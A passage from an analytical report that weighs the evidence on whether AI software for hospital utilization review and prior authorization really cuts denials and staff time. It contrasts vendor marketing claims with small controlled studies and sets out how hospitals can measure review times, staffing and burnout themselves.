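PHTI describes a related model in which the insurer's software responds while the doctor is still with the patient. If a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, the software could offer immediate approval for 12 and list what the doctor must document to get the rest. In one pilot of drug approvals at the Cleveland Clinic, Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. Optum shares a parent company with the insurer UnitedHealthcare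 and was reporting on its own product. A drug request is also much simpler than a hospital stay whose course may change overnight.

Federal rules will make records easier to exchange. From January 1, 2027, Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan must let providers look up authorization requirements and receive decisions electronically. More than 50 insurers have also promised to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. PHTI's participants expected these measures to help mainly with straightforward requests and clerical gaps, because each insurer can keep its own definition of medical necessity.

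A shared score moves the conflict over money to the choice of cutoff. Lowering the cutoff classifies more stays as inpatient, which costs the insurer money, while raising it costs the hospital money. The side with more bargaining power may get the cutoff it wants, and every decision will then look objective because it follows from a score. Patients take no part in that negotiation, although their nursing-facility coverage may depend on the result. For Medicare Advantage patients, the two-midnight rule applies regardless of any contract terms about scores.

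The hospital and insurer may also make the same mistake. When they review a case separately, one may catch the other's error. If both rely on the same score, a patient with an unusual illness can get the wrong status without either side disputing it, so the denial rate can be low despite such errors.

A hospital that shares software with only one insurer can test its effect by comparing changes in final denials, observation rates and exchanges per case for that insurer with the changes for its other insurers. Physicians who haven't seen the software's score should also audit a sample of the stays that both sides approved automatically. If denials fall and the audited error rate doesn't rise, the shared software has probably removed waste. If denials fall because the hospital has accepted observation status for patients who qualified as inpatients, the insurer still pays less for those stays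 and only gets the reduction earlier.

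## Whether staff save time

The software could benefit a hospital even if denials don't fall, because nurses might finish the same reviews in less time. Vendors report that it cuts review time by 40% to 80%. More careful studies of similar work have found reductions of roughly 10% to 40%, but none covered utilization review.

### Duke's authorization assistant

Duke University Health System's drug authorization assistant handles most steps of a request, from checking the chart against the insurer's criteria to drafting the letter. A staff member enters the patient's record number, and the software retrieves notes, lab results, medication orders and diagnosis codes, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. The date defaults to the current day, but the user can change it to prepare an appeal.

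In a retrospective evaluation, the team worked out the right answer for each criterion in past approvals and denials, then compared the assistant's answers with those. *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant* (Dutta, 2026) gives the sample sizes for two of the drugs, and the Pluvicto numbers can be calculated from the totals of 83 cases and 970 criteria. All the scores are probably a little high because they include cases the team reran after fixing an error.

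| Drug | Past cases | Criteria per case | Criteria answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocrevus (multiple sclerosis) | 30 | 12 | 100% |
| Botox (migraine) | 31 | 14 | 99% |
| Pluvicto (prostate cancer) | 22 | 8 | 98% |

Duke planned to measure the time per request, staff time, appeal turnaround and denials. The assistant went live in January 2026, but neither the institute's April account nor DIHI's July annual report gives results for any of these. Dutta concludes that such tools have strong potential to reduce the administrative burden, but this is a forecast based on accuracy. Nobody timed a person doing the work with and without the assistant.

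The Duke requests are also for drugs given by infusion or injection. A nurse usually prepares one request for a course of treatment, whereas a hospital stay may need a new review every day or two. Even if staff at Duke saved time, that would therefore be weak evidence that staff would save time on reviews of inpatient status.

### Review times that vendors report

Most published times for utilization review itself come from marketing. MCG Health's *MCG and Norton Healthcare to Highlight the Benefits of AI-Enabled Utilization Review* (2026) is a press release for a conference breakfast, and Content Engine's *Leaders from Sharp HealthCare and MCG Discuss AI-Driven Utilization Management Success* announced a similar talk a year earlier. Iodine Software's figures appear in Fierce Healthcare's coverage of its product launch and in its customer case study, *Transforming Utilization Management to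 Deliver $13M in Annualized Revenue* (2025). HIT Consultant reported a pilot of Xsolis's software at Beacon Health System. Xsolis published its Baylor figure on its own website, and SmarterDx published its figure on its own website too, in *Why utilization management teams need clinical AI now*.

| Customer and vendor | Time before | Time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton Healthcare, MCG | Not given | Under 3 minutes | Not given |
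| Sharp HealthCare, MCG | Not given | Under 3 minutes | 80% |
| Average user, Iodine | About 15 minutes | 5 to 7 minutes | 53% to 67% |
| Baptist Hospitals of Southeast Texas, Iodine | Not given | Not given | Half |
| University of Kansas Health System, Iodine | 15 to 20 minutes | 5 to 7 minutes | 53% to 75% |
| Beacon Health System, Xsolis | 15 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 69% |
| Baylor Scott & White Health, Xsolis | Not given | Not given | 61% |
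| Unnamed customers, SmarterDx | Not given | Not given | 42% |

The accounts of Norton, Baptist, Kansas, Baylor and SmarterDx don't say how many reviews were timed or how, and they have no comparison group. The same vendors' denial results have similar gaps.

Norton's figure comes from MCG's director of product management. A Norton manager also says in the release that reviews are faster and more consistent, but gives no figure in minutes. Nobody can calculate Norton's saving without knowing how long its reviews took before. Sharp's 80% implies that its reviews used to take up to 15 minutes.

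The Baptist claim has changed in retelling. *Understanding the Consequences of Poor Utilization Management*, a blog post by the vendor Simbo AI, says the hospital's review time fell from 15 minutes to between 5 and 7. In Fierce Healthcare's article, Priti Shah, then Iodine's chief technology and product officer, gives those figures as the average for nurses using the software. In a statement that Iodine Software (2024) released at the launch, Baptist's director of case management said only that the software had cut review time by half, which would be 7.5 minutes if Baptist also started at 15.

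Another Iodine Software case study, about an unnamed Midwestern health system, reports the same minutes as the Kansas study in almost the same wording, so counting both may mean counting one hospital twice.

SmarterDx gives no customer, date or sample for its 42% figure. On another page, it advertises savings of "up to 40%" for utilization review nurses. The 42% exceeds that maximum, though the two figures may measure different things.

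For Baylor, Xsolis refers readers to earlier coverage in the trade publication HealthLeaders, where the 61% figure may have first appeared. Baylor's published study of the Xsolis score examined its accuracy, so it doesn't support the time claim. The Beacon pilot is better documented, with a stated length of three months and times from before and after. HIT Consultant gives the reduction as 68% and Xsolis' *Transforming the Initial Review Process* gives it as 69%, a difference due only to rounding. Xsolis has also advertised savings of "up to 83%", which it credits to a study by Chilmark Research, but hospitals can learn little from a best case about what to expect.

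### Two more careful measurements

Bayer's French drug-safety staff write to patients and health professionals who report side effects, to ask for missing details. Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, timed 122 of these cases. Three employees handled 48 cases without AI over nine weeks, then 74 over another nine weeks with a language model drafting the letters. The timing ended when the employee had sent the letter and completed the database entry, so it included time spent correcting the draft.

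The average time per case fell from 22.25 minutes to 16.97. After adjustment for the employee, the type of recipient and the number of questions, the saving was 23.3% (95% confidence interval 13.8% to 32.8%), or about five minutes per case. The researchers estimate that this would save the team 10.7 working days a year.

All three employees worked without the tool first, so this is a before-and-after comparison, although the title calls it a crossover study. One of them was new and would probably have become faster anyway. The researchers also couldn't measure how complex each case was. Recipients answered 36% of the letters drafted with AI and 42% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that AI made the letters somewhat less effective.

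Most of the time saved seems to have come from the slow cases. Cases took between 9 and 38 minutes without the tool and between 10 and 25 with it. If utilization review follows the same pattern, a hospital where most reviews are quick and routine will save less time than one with many long charts.

A randomized trial of Scout, Duke's chart-search tool, used tasks closer to a review nurse's work. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, asked 20 staff in seven specialties to complete tasks such as preparing a patient's case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Each person did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record, in random order. Everyone in a specialty received the same ten charts, so the researchers could adjust for how difficult each chart was.

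A task took 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 without it, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 44%). These times included writing the request and waiting for the answer, and participants were instructed to verify their work. Senior physicians who didn't know which answers came from Scout rated Scout's answers no less accurate than the others, and more complete.

This trial is good evidence that AI can shorten chart review without an obvious loss of quality, but it was small, and the institution that ran it also built Scout and licenses the tool to other health systems. Utilization review nurses also call physicians and enter information on insurers' websites, and faster chart search doesn't shorten either task.

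### Why advertised savings may be too large

Some estimates leave out the time people spend checking the AI's output. Another Duke tool reads a new cancer patient's chart and recommends which specialist the patient should see and how soon. DIHI estimates that it saved 15.74 hours over its first 77 patients. A coordinator takes 10 to 15 minutes to review a chart, and the software takes 14 seconds. The estimate equals the difference between 12.5 minutes and 14 seconds, multiplied by 77. It doesn't include the time a coordinator still spends reviewing each recommendation before booking the appointment. If that review takes four minutes, the saving falls to about 10.6 hours.

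Experienced staff may check AI output more thoroughly. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, the senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticizing the AI's output. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found that physicians' reviews also tended to take longer when the AI's notes were wordier. A hospital that asks its vendor for more detailed summaries may therefore lose some of the time it hoped to save.

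Users can also misjudge how much time they save. Yeh and colleagues report that in a survey of 100 Scout users, respondents described saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review. The trial measured a saving of 3.6 minutes per task. Both could be right, because the trial's tasks were fairly short. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), a study of AI summaries for cancer radiation staff, respondents' estimated savings added up to about 560 minutes a day across the group, but the time spent reviewing charts didn't consistently fall.

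Other changes can shorten reviews. When Kansas adopted Iodine's software, it also separated utilization review from case management, let nurses spend all their time on reviews, and assigned each nurse to particular insurers. A nurse who deals with one insurer all day and no longer has to arrange discharges would probably work faster with any software.

Counting the tasks that staff avoid doesn't measure how much time they save. Stanford's infection screen would have removed about two thirds of the charts from manual review, but the remaining charts may take the longest to read.

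The vendors could still be right about some hospitals. Bayer's tool used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, and only drafted letters. A newer system that also finds the evidence and fills in the criteria could save much more time. Gao and colleagues suggest that their own result may also be conservative, since AI should help most with long and complicated records.

### How to time a review

The hospital should time the whole review, from when the nurse opens the chart until she has no more work to do on the case. If the insurer sends the summary back because a date is wrong, the time spent correcting it counts toward that review, even if the correction happens two days later.

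System logs can cover every case at little cost, but they may keep counting time while a nurse takes a call about another patient, and they miss work outside the system. An observer can account for both the interruptions and the outside work, though nurses may work differently when watched. The hospital can use logs for all reviews and have an observer time a few shifts to see how far off the logs are.

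The cases also have to be equally difficult. The hospital should compare first reviews with first reviews, for patients with the same insurers and similar lengths of stay. If nurses use the software mainly on short charts, it will look faster than it is. The hospital could also copy the Scout trial and give its nurses two sets of old charts. Half of the nurses would use the software only on the first set and the other half only on the second, so each chart is reviewed with and without it. This test won't include calls to physicians, so the hospital should still time live work.

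Nurses are often slow in their first weeks with the software, so the hospital should exclude those weeks when it estimates the lasting effect, but still subtract the time lost to training and slower work from the total time saved. If ten nurses each spend two hours in training, a saving of six minutes per review makes up those 20 hours after 200 reviews. Some nurses should keep working without the software during the same months for comparison, because other changes, such as an insurer shortening its form, may affect everyone's review times.

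The larger the time saving, the fewer reviews a hospital needs to detect it. Suppose individual review times have a standard deviation of six minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-minute difference, the hospital needs about 63 reviews with the software and 63 without. For a one-minute difference, it needs about 565 of each. Reviews by the same nurse tend to resemble each other, so the hospital should include several nurses and use more reviews than these figures suggest.

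Suppose a review takes 15 minutes by hand, including any corrections, and the vendor promises to cut it to 6. The hospital's measurements might look like this:

| Minutes per review | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and completing the review | 15 | 6 |
| Checking the output against the chart | 0 | 2 |
| Redoing failed cases, on average | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The software saves 6 minutes instead of the promised 9, a reduction of 40% rather than 60%. The 1 minute for failures is an average. For example, one review in ten might need another 10 minutes because the summary used the wrong day's results. The hospital should compare average times rather than medians, because the median review needs no rework and would take only 8 minutes.

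For 1,000 reviews a month, the software saves 100 hours, not the 150 that the vendor's figure implied. If the hospital also audits 100 charts without the software's output, at 15 minutes each, the audit takes 25 hours and reduces the saving to 75 hours, half the implied amount.

The audit is necessary because nurses can also save time by skipping the check. Their reviews would then take 7 minutes, which would look like an improvement to a manager who saw only the timings. A review time under 3 minutes deserves the same scrutiny, because it could mean either that the software presents the evidence very clearly or that nurses no longer open the notes.

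### What hospitals do with the time

Vendors describe several uses for the saved time but give little evidence of how staff used it. HIT Consultant reports that faster reviews allowed Beacon to do more of them per day. Norton's manager said nurses could focus on the most complex cases, and Baptist's director said hers could focus more on understanding patients' needs, but neither gave figures.

More reviews are useful if some patients weren't getting one in time. Xsolis says that Inova Health System completed 80% of its reviews within 24 hours of admission, which gives staff a better chance of correcting a patient's status before discharge, but the claim would be more informative with the earlier percentage. If every patient already gets a prompt review, reviewing the same charts more often may achieve little. It might be better to spend the time on harder cases, where a nurse may need to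 call the physician about a missing plan.

Nurses who only review charts are less likely to use any saved time for patient contact. In hospitals where case managers also do the reviews, they could use the time to arrange discharges and explain to patients what observation status might cost them.

The hospital could also employ fewer nurses. Xsolis reports that Baylor's "staffing burden" fell by 25%, but doesn't say whether this means fewer nurses, fewer hours or less overtime. This is much less than the 61% reduction in the time for initial reviews. The two figures would be consistent if initial reviews took up about 41% of nurses' time and nothing else changed, since 61% of 41% is 25%. In that case, a hospital that budgeted for 61% fewer nursing hours would be badly short of staff.

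In the earlier example, the 75 hours saved each month equal slightly less than half of one full-time nurse's work. If ten nurses share the saving, each gains less than two hours a week, a few minutes at a time. The hospital can use that time well only if it decides which work the nurses should add, such as a full review of every chart with missing information.

Faster approvals are a separate benefit from saved staff time. Beacon says that three national insurers now approve its requests in two days instead of four or five. Most of that time is spent waiting, so a faster approval doesn't save a nurse two or three days of work.

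### Physicians' time, workload and burnout

The utilization review times in the vendor table are for nurses and other reviewers, not physician advisors. Duke's orthopedics department offers some indirect evidence about physicians. Its surgeons spent one or two hours a month on peer-to-peer calls in 2023 and several hours a week by 2025. DIHI says surgeons reported fewer calls and less rewriting of notes after they began using a tool that checks surgical notes for missing documentation, but DIHI does not say how many calls they had afterward.

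Saving nurses' time can also create work for physicians. Suppose faster reviews let nurses examine another 200 cases a month and they refer 10% of those to the physician advisor. At 30 minutes each, the 20 extra referrals take 10 physician hours. That may be worthwhile if the cases needed a physician, but the hospital has to count those hours at a physician's rate of pay.

The evidence is much better for physicians who use AI scribes to write visit notes. A study in *JAMA* compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with about 6,770 who didn't. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day (10%) on documentation but only 13 fewer (3%) in the electronic record overall, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone to other work in the record. Adopters also had about half a visit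 more per week. Their work in the record outside working hours didn't change significantly; The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* puts the reduction at about three minutes per eight-hour day.

The randomized trial *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual routine and used system logs to measure how long they spent writing notes. HealthDay reports that the scribes cut this time by nearly 10%. This is well below the savings that utilization review vendors advertise, though writing a visit note is different work from searching a chart for admission criteria.

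Software can make work feel easier even when it saves little time. In the Scout trial, participants' average workload rating fell from 32.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale with Scout. Mental demand and effort fell most. Frustration barely changed, and participants thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout, although the blinded physicians disagreed. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of an answer when they haven't found the evidence themselves.

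In the study of kidney specialists and obstetricians, workload fell by about six points for both junior and senior clinicians, but the change was statistically significant only for the juniors. SmarterDx advertises a 31% reduction in "cognitive burden" without saying how it measured this.

Burnout is harder to link to the software. In scribe pilots at six health systems, the share of clinicians who reported burnout fell from about 52% to 39%, according to UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*. The *JAMA* study's senior author thinks the modest time savings probably don't fully explain such changes. Clinicians may value looking at the patient instead of the screen, but a nurse who reviews charts all day wouldn't get that benefit. Among surveyed Scout users, 66% agreed that it would reduce their burnout, but that is an expectation,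 not a measured change.

The vendors' accounts contain no measurements of burnout among utilization review nurses. Norton's manager says that AI improves satisfaction and retention, but gives no figures. A nurse who spends less time copying laboratory values may like her job more, while one who must now complete 50 reviews a day instead of 30 may not. A hospital can measure the effect by giving nurses the same short workload survey before the rollout and six months later, and comparing their answers with those of nurses who haven't started using the software.
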